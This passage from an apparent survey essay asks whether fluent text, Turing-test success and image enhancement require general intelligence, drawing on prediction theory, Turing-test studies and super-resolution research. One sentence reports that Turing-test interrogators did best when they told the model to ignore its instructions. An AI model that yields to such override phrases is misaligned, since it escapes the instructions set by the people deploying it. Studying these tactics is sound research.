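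A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in those terms, and that date matches the bend in METR's chart. If so, the steep line mostly shows one company catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it far into the future. But a few months of data are too little to tell whether this is a burst of catching up or a lasting change of speed.

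If lower loss brings more ability, the trend in measured ability should have shifted when the trend in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes, one of them Epoch's, show no such shift. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indexes but not the loss. They presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than METR's usual reports.

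When the chart came out, Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes him. In 2020, Branwen had written "I don't know" when asked what a model would gain from a loss 30 percent lower than GPT-3's.

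## Fluent text and convincing conversation without general intelligence

The argument from prediction applies to very good predictors. A much weaker predictor might still write fluent pages and hold convincing conversations, since people don't check most of what they read or hear. So a machine could meet the looser standards for text generation long before it had general intelligence.

### Babbling

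Robin Hanson, an economist, made this argument in *Better Babblers* in 2017, two years before GPT-2. He treats knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. The simplest part is knowing which words are common, followed by which word tends to follow a given word, then a given pair, and so on. The same idea applies at larger scales, such as what kind of second chapter suits a given first chapter. A program with a large collection of text can learn the short combinations by counting. Hanson thought that much of what experts know comes instead from "deep" structures of concepts that short combinations don't capture.

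Hanson had graded student essays for eighteen years, and he thought the median student mostly learned shallow patterns. These students know a subject's vocabulary and which phrases sound good together. But if the correct answer to an exam question differs from the one the usual phrases suggest, most of them get it wrong. Hanson called this babbling. He also heard it in polite conversation, inspirational talks and the remarks of pundits on subjects they don't understand. If he is right, people produce a good deal of their speech without reasoning, and a machine can match that speech without reasoning too.

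He expected people to respond by talking in ways machines could not copy. People might make more sense, develop a distinctive personal style, or adopt the ironic insider talk common on Twitter, which might change too quickly for a machine to have enough data to copy it.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the writer Sarah Constantin describes reading the hand-picked samples from OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2. They looked like ordinary news stories, press releases and fantasy novels when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In a sample about newly discovered unicorns, a scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", and the next sentence calls them "four-horned". In a scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk.

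These mistakes are easy to miss because every phrase suits its genre. Someone skimming notices the style and a few evocative words, and both "morning mist" and "dusk" belong in a fantasy novel. Readers notice the contradiction only if they remember the time of day from one clause to the next. Constantin caught the absurdities in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but she thought a sample about video games seemed fine, and that subject didn't interest her. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when they were looking for flaws. She also noticed that not understanding a paragraph feels the same whether the paragraph is difficult or meaningless, and that she tended to blame herself.

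She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person on autopilot. She also believed that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning. Later models have disproved this, but her observation about readers doesn't depend on it.

Constantin also wrote that she couldn't tell from casual conversation how well people reasoned. Job applicants who failed a simple mathematics problem had seemed just as bright as those who solved it. Two commenters replied that they could often tell, though one said it sometimes took a while. Constantin suggested that they probably asked more probing questions than she did. Such differences in questioning are also a reason to expect different judges to get different results in a Turing test.

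### Generating a language without identifying it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), proved a theorem about a similar gap, between producing valid sentences and knowing the language they belong to. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite, and can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. An opponent secretly chooses one candidate and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, leaving none out forever. Nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are correct. It can attempt either of two tasks:

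- **Identification:** After each new string, the learner names a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one.
- **Generation:** After each new string, the learner produces a string it hasn't seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces belong to the language.

Mark Gold showed in 1967 that it is impossible to identify which language in a family is the right one, even for some simple families. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it is possible to generate text in the right language for every list of candidate languages.

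Generating from a language can be easier than identifying it, as an example with integers in place of sentences shows. Let the candidates be "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all integers". Suppose the lowest number shown so far is −5. If the learner settles on "from −5 up", the opponent can show −6, then −7 after the next guess, and so on forever. If the learner settles on "all integers", the opponent can stop going lower. So no strategy always identifies the language. Generation is easy, because the learner can name a number larger than any it has seen, and that number belongs to every candidate.

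The general method also looks for safe choices. The learner discards every candidate that lacks a string the opponent has shown. It then searches a growing portion of the list for surviving candidates that lie entirely inside every earlier survivor, and generates from the last one it finds. Suppose the true language is hundredth on the list. Each of the 99 candidates before it either contains the whole true language or lacks one of its strings. The opponent eventually has to show the missing strings, so the learner discards the candidates that lack them. Once all of those are gone, the true language passes the learner's test. Any later candidate that passes must lie inside the true language, so everything the learner generates from then on is valid, though it never finds out that it has reached this stage.

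The learner succeeds by giving up variety. In the integer example, it names only large numbers and ignores most of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a known fault of generative models, which can end up producing only a narrow range of outputs. Early on, their learner has the opposite problem and produces strings that fit a plausible candidate but not the true language. They compare these strings to a language model's false statements.

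They also proved that, for a finite list of candidate languages, some fixed number of examples is always enough for generation. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) asked how large that number can be, in a paper whose main title is also *Language Generation in the Limit* and which first appeared in 2025. Generation is difficult when candidates share a large but finite set of strings. If the opponent has shown exactly those strings, any new string might belong to the wrong language.

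For context-free languages, whose rules allow phrases to nest inside phrases, no program can calculate how many examples a learner needs, even when there are only two candidate languages. The proof turns a computer program into two grammars whose languages share exactly 2^t strings if the program stops after t steps. A method for calculating the number of examples would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do that. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends the result to learners that see some incorrect examples.

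Regular languages are simpler, since a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize each one. The number of examples needed is computable but can be enormous. For ten regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each with a ten-state machine, Arenas and colleagues guarantee that 2^(10^10) examples, a number with about three billion digits, are enough. They also prove that growth of this kind is unavoidable for some families.

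Neither result settles much about natural language. The theorem on generation sets no time limit and lets a learner stay in a narrow part of the language. The results on sample size cover the worst families of languages that anyone could construct, while real text has strong regularities that models can use. The learner can also check whether a string belongs to a candidate language, which can help a lot. The help is modest if the candidates are grammars, but if the language is "all correct answers to examination questions", the learner needs a way to recognize correct answers before it starts.

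The theorem weakens the idea that a writer must work out the rules behind a text before writing it, but it doesn't show whether language models work them out anyway.

### The doubters

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 on short stories he had written. He granted that it was remarkably fluent and usually kept to the topic and characters. It continued "I grew up in Rome" with a mention of speaking fluent Italian, but it had somebody from Hamburg speak fluent English and somebody from Mykonos speak fluent Creole. When a story put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave the total as 24 for four plates with one cookie each.

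Marcus blamed the training objective, which is to predict the next word. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, had said that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people often understand sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but they could still follow him. For Marcus, understanding means working out what has happened and keeping track of people and objects.

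The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting, but Sutskever's claim was about whether a machine could predict perfectly without understanding. Perfect prediction in this sense only requires giving the poet's next word the right probability, not guessing it. GPT-2's predictions were far from perfect, so its mistakes are not evidence against the claim. Marcus thought they meant it was time to invest in other approaches, but later models that began with the same kind of training count trophies and cookies correctly. His examples are still good evidence that a model can be fluent without being able to follow a simple story.

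Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study computational linguistics, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and if the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply that this is a great idea. But when she says that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can make with some sticks, the octopus can't give her useful help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

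Language models learn from much more text than the octopus did. Their training data includes accounts of bears, sticks and improvised weapons by millions of people, and the relations among those words reflect relations among the things. Current models can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's story was about a failure that anyone could observe, and that failure has become much rarer as models have learned from more text, though they could reply that the models still have only a very large stock of patterns.

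The doubters disagree about the value of text on its own. Marcus thought it absurd to excuse GPT-2 for never having seen pictures. His example was the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which people understand without pictures. But those people have seen shoes and babies, so the example doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divided language ability into formal competence, which means knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, which means using the language to do things in the world. They judged the models of the time surprisingly good at formal competence but spotty at functional competence. The distinction comes from neuroscience. *Large Language Models* (2023) explains that people who have lost much of their grammar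 to aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may still solve logic puzzles, compose music and work out what others are thinking.

Aphasia shows that an adult can lose language and still think, but not that anyone could acquire language without thinking. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes this objection, noting that separate mechanisms in the brain need not have developed separately. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for a similar split inside models. It reports little overlap between the parts that handle grammar and those that handle functional tasks, but also little overlap among the parts for different grammatical tasks, so the models don't have one distinct language system as the brain seems to.

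Mahowald and colleagues also wrote that a model would need both kinds of competence to use language as people do. If so, models can produce fluent text early, but full command of language still requires a great deal of thought. That is consistent with writing being AI-complete, if "writing" means more than fluency.

Some doubters have partly changed their minds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had long argued that human language depends on experience outside language, so a program without that experience could not perform consistently. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* (2023), he admitted that ChatGPT did well enough for most everyday exchanges with strangers, and called his side's arguments "challenged or broken". He still didn't believe that ChatGPT understood anything.

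He also reconsidered the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce perfect Chinese replies. Searle argued that no understanding is involved. In 2002 Brooks had answered that the whole system might understand, and that the room would be too slow for our intuitions about it to mean much. Now a laptop could store the rules and a data center could run them at the speed of conversation. By his old argument, ChatGPT ought to understand Chinese, but he didn't think it did, and he conceded that his two positions were inconsistent.

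Searle's Chinese room gives perfect answers whether or not anything in it understands. We therefore can't use it to predict what a machine will be able to do, which is what AI-completeness is about. Bender and Koller's octopus is more useful here because they predicted it would fail.

### What models represent inside

If a model learns only which words go together, nothing inside it should correspond to the situation the words describe. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves written as the names of squares. They never showed it a board or gave it the rules, but almost every move it proposed was legal.

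The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. It got about 98 percent of the squares right, compared with about 74 percent when the same method was used on an untrained model. To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered the internal numbers as though a disc had changed color. The model's next moves then tended to be legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This is strong evidence that predicting text can produce a working model of something the text never describes. But Othello is an easy case, because it has 64 squares and a few exact rules, and the researchers could generate millions of games.

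In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. One model produced valid routes almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its directions, the map included streets that couldn't exist. When they forced a few detours, the model often got lost. This is close to the situation in the theorem, because the model produced valid output with the wrong underlying structure, although only unusual trips exposed the difference.

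In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed language model. They asked it for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Though the model writes one token at a time, they found internal activity for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word, even though "green" didn't rhyme.

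The same project traced how the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin, and when the researchers replaced Texas with California, it answered Sacramento. So the model used the state as an intermediate step, rather than only recalling a link between Dallas and Austin. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a few clear examples cannot show how much of the model's writing works this way.

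### The Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program could not pass by babbling. In 2011 he proposed asking what "it" refers to in pairs of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, and people get both right easily. Since the two sentences are almost identical, Levesque expected a program to need some knowledge of objects and containers to answer correctly. He named the pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

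At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 percent, not far above guessing. GPT-2 reached about 71 percent in 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues further trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on tens of thousands of similar questions. It scored 90 percent, the level the contest had required for its main prize. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88 percent without that extra training. RoBERTa couldn't hold a conversation or do most other intellectual work.

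The models did well partly because some questions were easier than intended. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof, after which the owner has to "get it removed". "Removed" goes naturally with "tree", and "repaired" with "roof", so word associations are enough to tell what "it" refers to. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that this applied to 37 of the 273 standard questions, too few to explain a score of 90 percent. The models had evidently also learned a good deal about which situations are plausible. They could do so without the rest of general intelligence, because the schemas tested only a small part of what people do when they read.

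### Turing tests with language models

The Turing test ought to be harder, because the interrogator can ask anything and follow up on a suspicious reply. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. A third experiment gave 205 online workers fifteen minutes.

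One set of instructions gave the model some recent news and details of the game, and told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human. Another also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranges the user's own words using simple rules.

The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human. They chose the real person the rest of the time, so 50 percent means they did no better than chance.

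| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
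| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute experiments, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games when it used the persona and 36 percent when it didn't. In earlier tests, judges held one conversation at a time, so they could call everyone human. Brooks reports that in a 2023 study of this kind, judges accepted GPT-4 as human in 41 percent of games and real people in 63 percent.

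The result depends heavily on the persona, which may seem to explain it away. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that further training could build the same behavior into a model. They also argue that superficial tricks are not enough, because a machine that scores above 50 percent has to seem more human in most games than the person it is paired with.

But the persona also makes the task easier, because an introverted nineteen-year-old can give short answers and admit to knowing little. Ignorance was one of the most reliable signs of a human in these games. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, then judged by writing style and the flow of the conversation. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won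 because they made mistakes as a person would.

The weaker machines' scores are further evidence that the test measures something other than intelligence. GPT-4o without a persona could explain physics and write programs, but it did no better than ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how poorly it fits their idea of an AI. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that some people accept that models have passed but deny this shows intelligence, while others deny that they have passed.

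Hanson forecast that people might retreat into insider talk that machines couldn't follow, but slang and internet culture made GPT-4.5's persona convincing.

### Longer tests and better questions

With fifteen minutes instead of five, interrogators still couldn't reliably tell LLaMa-3.1 from a person. Its score among online workers fell from 65 to 56 percent, and 56 percent is not significantly different from chance. GPT-5 scored lower in the long games than GPT-4.5 had in the short ones, but the cause is unclear because the model, the time limit and the participants had all changed.

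Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse because it had seen less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. They described the game to the model and asked it to write its own instructions, instead of writing a persona for it. They also told it to match the length of the human's answers. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

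This partly answers Bergen's remark, quoted by UC San Diego, that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 worked it out well enough when the researchers asked. However, the study is small, so the judges' true rate of identifying the human could be about two in three. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked a median of only five questions, so the test was less thorough than its length suggests.

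Judges also relied on poor clues. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories, tastes and personal experience worked somewhat better, as did questions aimed at known limitations of language models. Jones and Bergen likewise found that interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, though few tried either.

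Experts may know which questions will expose a model. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas but not when the questions turned to bodily experience. According to Segersven and Henttonen, it got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's games, but a climber can tell a good account of fear on a rock face from a merely plausible one, which most interrogators can't. The climbing study was a pilot with an older model, and a newer one might not fail in the same place.

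In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested experts of another kind, a person's friends and colleagues. They built a system to imitate one of the researchers from ten years of private messages. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues then chatted with the real person and an impersonator. They picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which is compatible with guessing. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend imitating the researcher and won seven. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so they couldn't ask the private questions that would have exposed an impostor. Even so, a distinctive personal style, another of Hanson's refuges, was less protection against imitation than one might expect.

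Other formats are harder for machines. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people distinguished real group discussions from simulated ones 61 percent of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse in speech, and none passed. The participants most familiar with AI were right 79 percent of the time, and the least familiar were right 64 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text, so the experienced listeners may have heard flaws in the voices.

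### Which kind of success the results concern

GPT-2 wrote passages that casual readers accepted, but it couldn't follow a story about three trophies. So the timing claim, that no machine will succeed at the task before general AI arrives, is false when the task is only to write fluent text.

The Turing tests concern human-level conversation, but the questioners were mostly untrained and rarely asked anything difficult. The timing claim is false by that standard too. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 (Jones and Bergen, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025), when other models could already do intellectual work that it couldn't. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, scored higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

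The conversion claim does no better by this standard. Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete relies on a questioner who can send the machine any problem and expect a solution. In these games, hardly anyone sent a hard problem, and a brilliant answer would probably have revealed that the machine was not human.

An ideal predictor has to cover the whole language and assign the right probabilities, and none of these results reaches that standard. The learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem can keep to a small part of the language forever. Used as a predictor, it would give zero probability to every valid sentence outside that part, and its loss would become infinite as soon as one appeared. The experiments on Othello and rhyme show that training on prediction can produce some of the mechanisms an ideal predictor would need, but the taxi model shows that nearly perfect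 output on ordinary cases does not guarantee them.

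## Why image enhancement and realistic pictures came first

When GPT-2 appeared in 2019, other programs had been making convincing photographs of nonexistent people for more than a year, and sharpening small photographs for even longer. One reason these came first is that a picture can look right even if the program made up most of the detail.

### Why the average picture is blurred

A super-resolution program has to choose among many sharp pictures that would all shrink to the same small one. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) enlarged faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, turning each pixel into 4,096. They point out that the number of possible originals grows exponentially with the enlargement.

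Researchers usually trained neural networks for this job on shrunken copies of photographs. The network enlarged each copy, and training reduced the squared difference between the enlarged copy's pixels and those of the original photograph. This method produces blurry images.

Suppose a shirt has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. In the small picture, a black pixel and its white neighbor merge into one gray pixel, so the program can't tell whether the original was black-white or white-black. If it guesses, the squared error on each pixel is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If it paints both pixels gray, at 0.5, the squared error is always 0.25. Training to minimize squared error therefore teaches the program to paint gray, even though the shirt has no gray in it.

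Menon and colleagues show that, in general, the answer with the lowest squared error is the average of all the realistic pictures that shrink to the given low-resolution image, weighted by how likely each one is. Where the possible originals differ a lot, as they do in hair, cloth and leaves, this average is blurry, and a better network would only compute the blurry average more precisely.

### Accuracy against realism

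Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that changing the measure of error does not remove the problem. They defined realism by imagining an ideal judge who sees either a real picture or one from the program and has to say which it is. The judge is right with probability

p = 1/2 + d/2,

where d is a distance between the program's pictures, taken as a whole, and real ones. It is 0 if both kinds of picture turn up with the same frequencies and 1 if they never overlap. Three ways of filling in the striped shirt show how realism and error are related.

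| How the program fills the two pixels | Average squared error | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gray | 0.25 | 100% |
| Gray half the time, otherwise a random guess at the stripes | 0.375 | 75% |
| Always a random guess at the stripes | 0.50 | 50% |

The theorem covers any measure of accuracy and any task in which the damaged picture leaves the original uncertain. As a program's permitted error shrinks, the best realism it can achieve never improves and usually gets worse. Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, which is the amount in the shirt example. A program can achieve perfect realism within this limit by drawing one of the possible originals at random, according to their probabilities.

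Choosing the single most likely original doesn't work as well. Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and blank squares, then had a program pick the most likely original. As the noise increased, the program returned more blanks. Every handwritten digit was slightly different, but all the blanks were identical, so a blank was the most likely single picture even though most of the originals were digits.

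They also compared 16 super-resolution programs at fourfold enlargement. None combined very low error with very high realism, and among the best programs, those with more realistic output had larger errors. Until 2016, all the programs had been accurate but unrealistic. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended the idea to compression, where file size also matters. A larger file rules out more possible originals, so the program has less detail to fill in.

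### How programs learned to invent detail

The programs that produced more realistic pictures used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has a generator network, which makes pictures, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell them from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. A gray patch where stripes should be is easy to detect, so the generator learns to draw stripes.

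For super-resolution, developers usually add the two goals together:

total loss = pixel error + λ × adversarial loss.

The number λ sets how much weight realism gets. Blau and Michaeli trained a series of networks, with λ between 0 and 0.3, to clean up noisy images of digits. As λ rose, the results went from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

Diffusion models, which later replaced GANs for most image generation, learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the small photograph as a guide. Many are trained to minimize squared error, so each prediction is again an average of possible pictures. But the program moves only a short way toward that average before it predicts again. If the random noise happens to look slightly more like black-white than white-black, the next prediction is closer to black-white,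 and after many steps the picture has clear stripes. Some recent super-resolution programs build on diffusion models that had already learned to make pictures from descriptions, and whose training images included a huge variety of textures.

### When the detail has to be true

PULSE, the program that Menon and colleagues built, uses StyleGAN, a GAN from the chip company NVIDIA that turns a list of random numbers into a face. PULSE searches through these lists until it finds a face that, when shrunk, matches the input. Forty people rated its eightfold enlargements from 1 to 5. PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best competing method. At 64-fold enlargement, its faces scored higher than the real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness, which is possible because the measure doesn't compare them with the originals.

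In June 2020, someone gave PULSE a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white. The face produced from Obama's picture met both of PULSE's goals, since it looked real and matched the low-resolution picture when shrunk. The artist Mario Klingemann remarked that millions of faces would probably meet both goals.

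People disagreed about why PULSE produced a white face. Its creators, Menon and colleagues, suspected the cause was the photographs used to train StyleGAN, and they cite an analysis in which 72.6 percent of StyleGAN's faces were white. Klingemann blamed PULSE's search, because he got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model by starting at different random points. Menon and colleagues also tried many starting points but found no effect. Under either explanation, the small picture held too little information to determine the face, so the result depended on the program's own tendencies.

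More intelligence would not have fixed this by itself. A person may recognize Obama in a very small picture, but only because they have seen many larger ones. *Show and Polish* (2025) notes that faces restored in video often look realistic but lose what distinguishes one person from another, so it gives the program a clear photograph of the same person to work from.

License plates are a useful test because a reading is either right or wrong. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) filmed vehicles on a Brazilian road both far from the camera and close up, so they could check readings of the distant plates against the close-up pictures. A plate-reading program got the whole plate right in about 2 percent of the distant pictures. The best super-resolution program, which had learned what plates look like and how their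 letters and digits are arranged, sharpened the pictures enough to raise this to about 30 percent. Combining readings from five successive pictures by majority vote raised it further, to between 42 and 45 percent. Learned knowledge and additional evidence both helped a great deal, but most of the plates were still misread.

General image editors have become good enough to compete with specialized restoration programs. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro editor on 14 tasks. They measured super-resolution accuracy in decibels, where higher is better and a drop of 3 means the squared error has doubled. On one standard set of photographs, Nano Banana Pro scored 20.3, against 24.6 for the most accurate specialized program, but it had the best naturalness score on all three sets they tested.

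That gap of 4.3 decibels means about 2.7 times the squared error. By Blau and Michaeli's theorem, perfect realism should require at most a doubling of the error, so the trade-off can't be the whole explanation. The editor sometimes added scenery around the edges, which misaligned its picture with the original and may explain part of the gap. It also turned badly blurred Chinese characters into sharp characters that were wrong or did not exist. Zuo and colleagues consider the editor suitable for casual photographs and artistic work but not where fidelity is critical.

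Its successor, Nano Banana 2, did better on a different set of pictures. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) reports 22.5 decibels for Nano Banana 2 and 22.7 for the best specialized program. Twenty people rated the results of five programs and gave Nano Banana 2 the highest average, but they rarely marked it down for changed colors or altered backgrounds. The model sometimes inserted objects or people who weren't there, especially in crowds and small faces. Across 35 test pictures, an ordinary instruction led to an average of two severe changes of this kind. Telling the model to stay faithful to the original reduced that to 0.5. This suggests that some of these additions were avoidable, and that the model had been favoring an attractive picture.

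Invented detail has already misled people looking for real suspects. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes how a Utah sheriff's office posted a "much clearer" version of an FBI photograph of a murder suspect. It was an AI image, and after the arrest people compared it with the mugshot and claimed that the police had the wrong man. In January 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of an immigration agent who had shot a woman. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the invented face spread with a name, and at least two unconnected men with that name became targets of public anger.

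*Hallucination Score* (2025) found that the usual measures of pixel accuracy and general image quality detect such errors poorly, so it used a vision-language model to look for them. *VHA* (2026) has such a model write questions about the original and the enlarged picture, then answer each question from both. If the answers differ, the enlarged picture is missing something or contains something the program added. Checking whether an enhancement is accurate therefore takes some of the scene understanding that people thought enhancement didn't need.

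Image enhancement is easy when any plausible detail will do. When the detail has to be correct, enhancement may require knowledge of the world, such as how license plates are laid out or which word fits on a sign. Or it may be impossible because the image no longer contains the information, in which case failure is not evidence that the task requires general intelligence.

### Why faces came before pages

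Any plausible detail will also do when generating a realistic face, since there is no original to match. The same is true of a made-up story, yet coherent stories took longer to achieve.

People tolerate small errors in pictures better than in text. Nano Banana Pro's score of 20.3 decibels means its pixels were typically off by about a tenth of the full brightness range, yet its pictures still looked natural. Text with a tenth of its letters wrong would look broken. A single change can also do much more damage in text. Deleting "not" from "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" could kill someone, whereas darkening one pixel in a portrait has no important effect.

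The difference between images and text is smaller if nobody looks closely. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, examined a picture that may have come from a request to "enhance" a frame of video. In the picture, a kneeling officer has no head and Pretti holds a gun, but the video shows that he was holding a phone. People shared the picture widely despite these errors, just as readers who skimmed GPT-2's story about unicorns missed the extra horns. Both media contain details that must be right, but in text they are more common and harder to separate from the rest.

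Length is another difficulty. Suppose a program has a 1 percent chance of contradicting itself in each sentence. A paragraph of ten sentences will be free of contradictions 90 percent of the time, but a chapter of 200 sentences only 13 percent of the time. In practice, one error can also lead to others. A language model is trained to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and may have to continue text unlike any in its training data. Researchers call this exposure bias. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, a blog post from the time of GPT-2, describes a sharp fall in quality after a certain length, based on evidence it calls anecdotal.

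StyleGAN avoids most of this by starting from a 4 by 4 grid and repeatedly doubling the resolution up to 1,024 by 1,024. It therefore sets the position of the head before it draws any hair, whereas a language model has to finalize its first sentence before it writes anything else.

The comparison with faces is also somewhat unfair because generating faces is a narrower task. StyleGAN's best-known version makes only portraits, which all have two eyes above a nose in the middle of the frame, while GPT-2 had to continue any page from the web. A comparable text task would be writing a single type of document, such as a weather forecast, which programs had been doing from templates since the 1990s.

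### The attempt to train text generators adversarially

GANs worked so well for pictures that many researchers tried them on text, but they ran into trouble because text consists of separate words. *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) also says that coherent writing had long been hard for neural networks because text is discrete.

A GAN learns through gradients, which indicate how a small change in each of the generator's internal numbers would affect the discriminator's score. In a picture, a small change makes a pixel slightly darker, and the score shifts slightly too. But no word lies one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog". If the generator's probability for "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, it will usually write the same word as before, so the score won't change. Researchers could have the generator write many sentences and reward the words in the successful ones, but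 this gives a very noisy signal. Or they could let it produce blends of words during training, which gives a steadier but biased signal.

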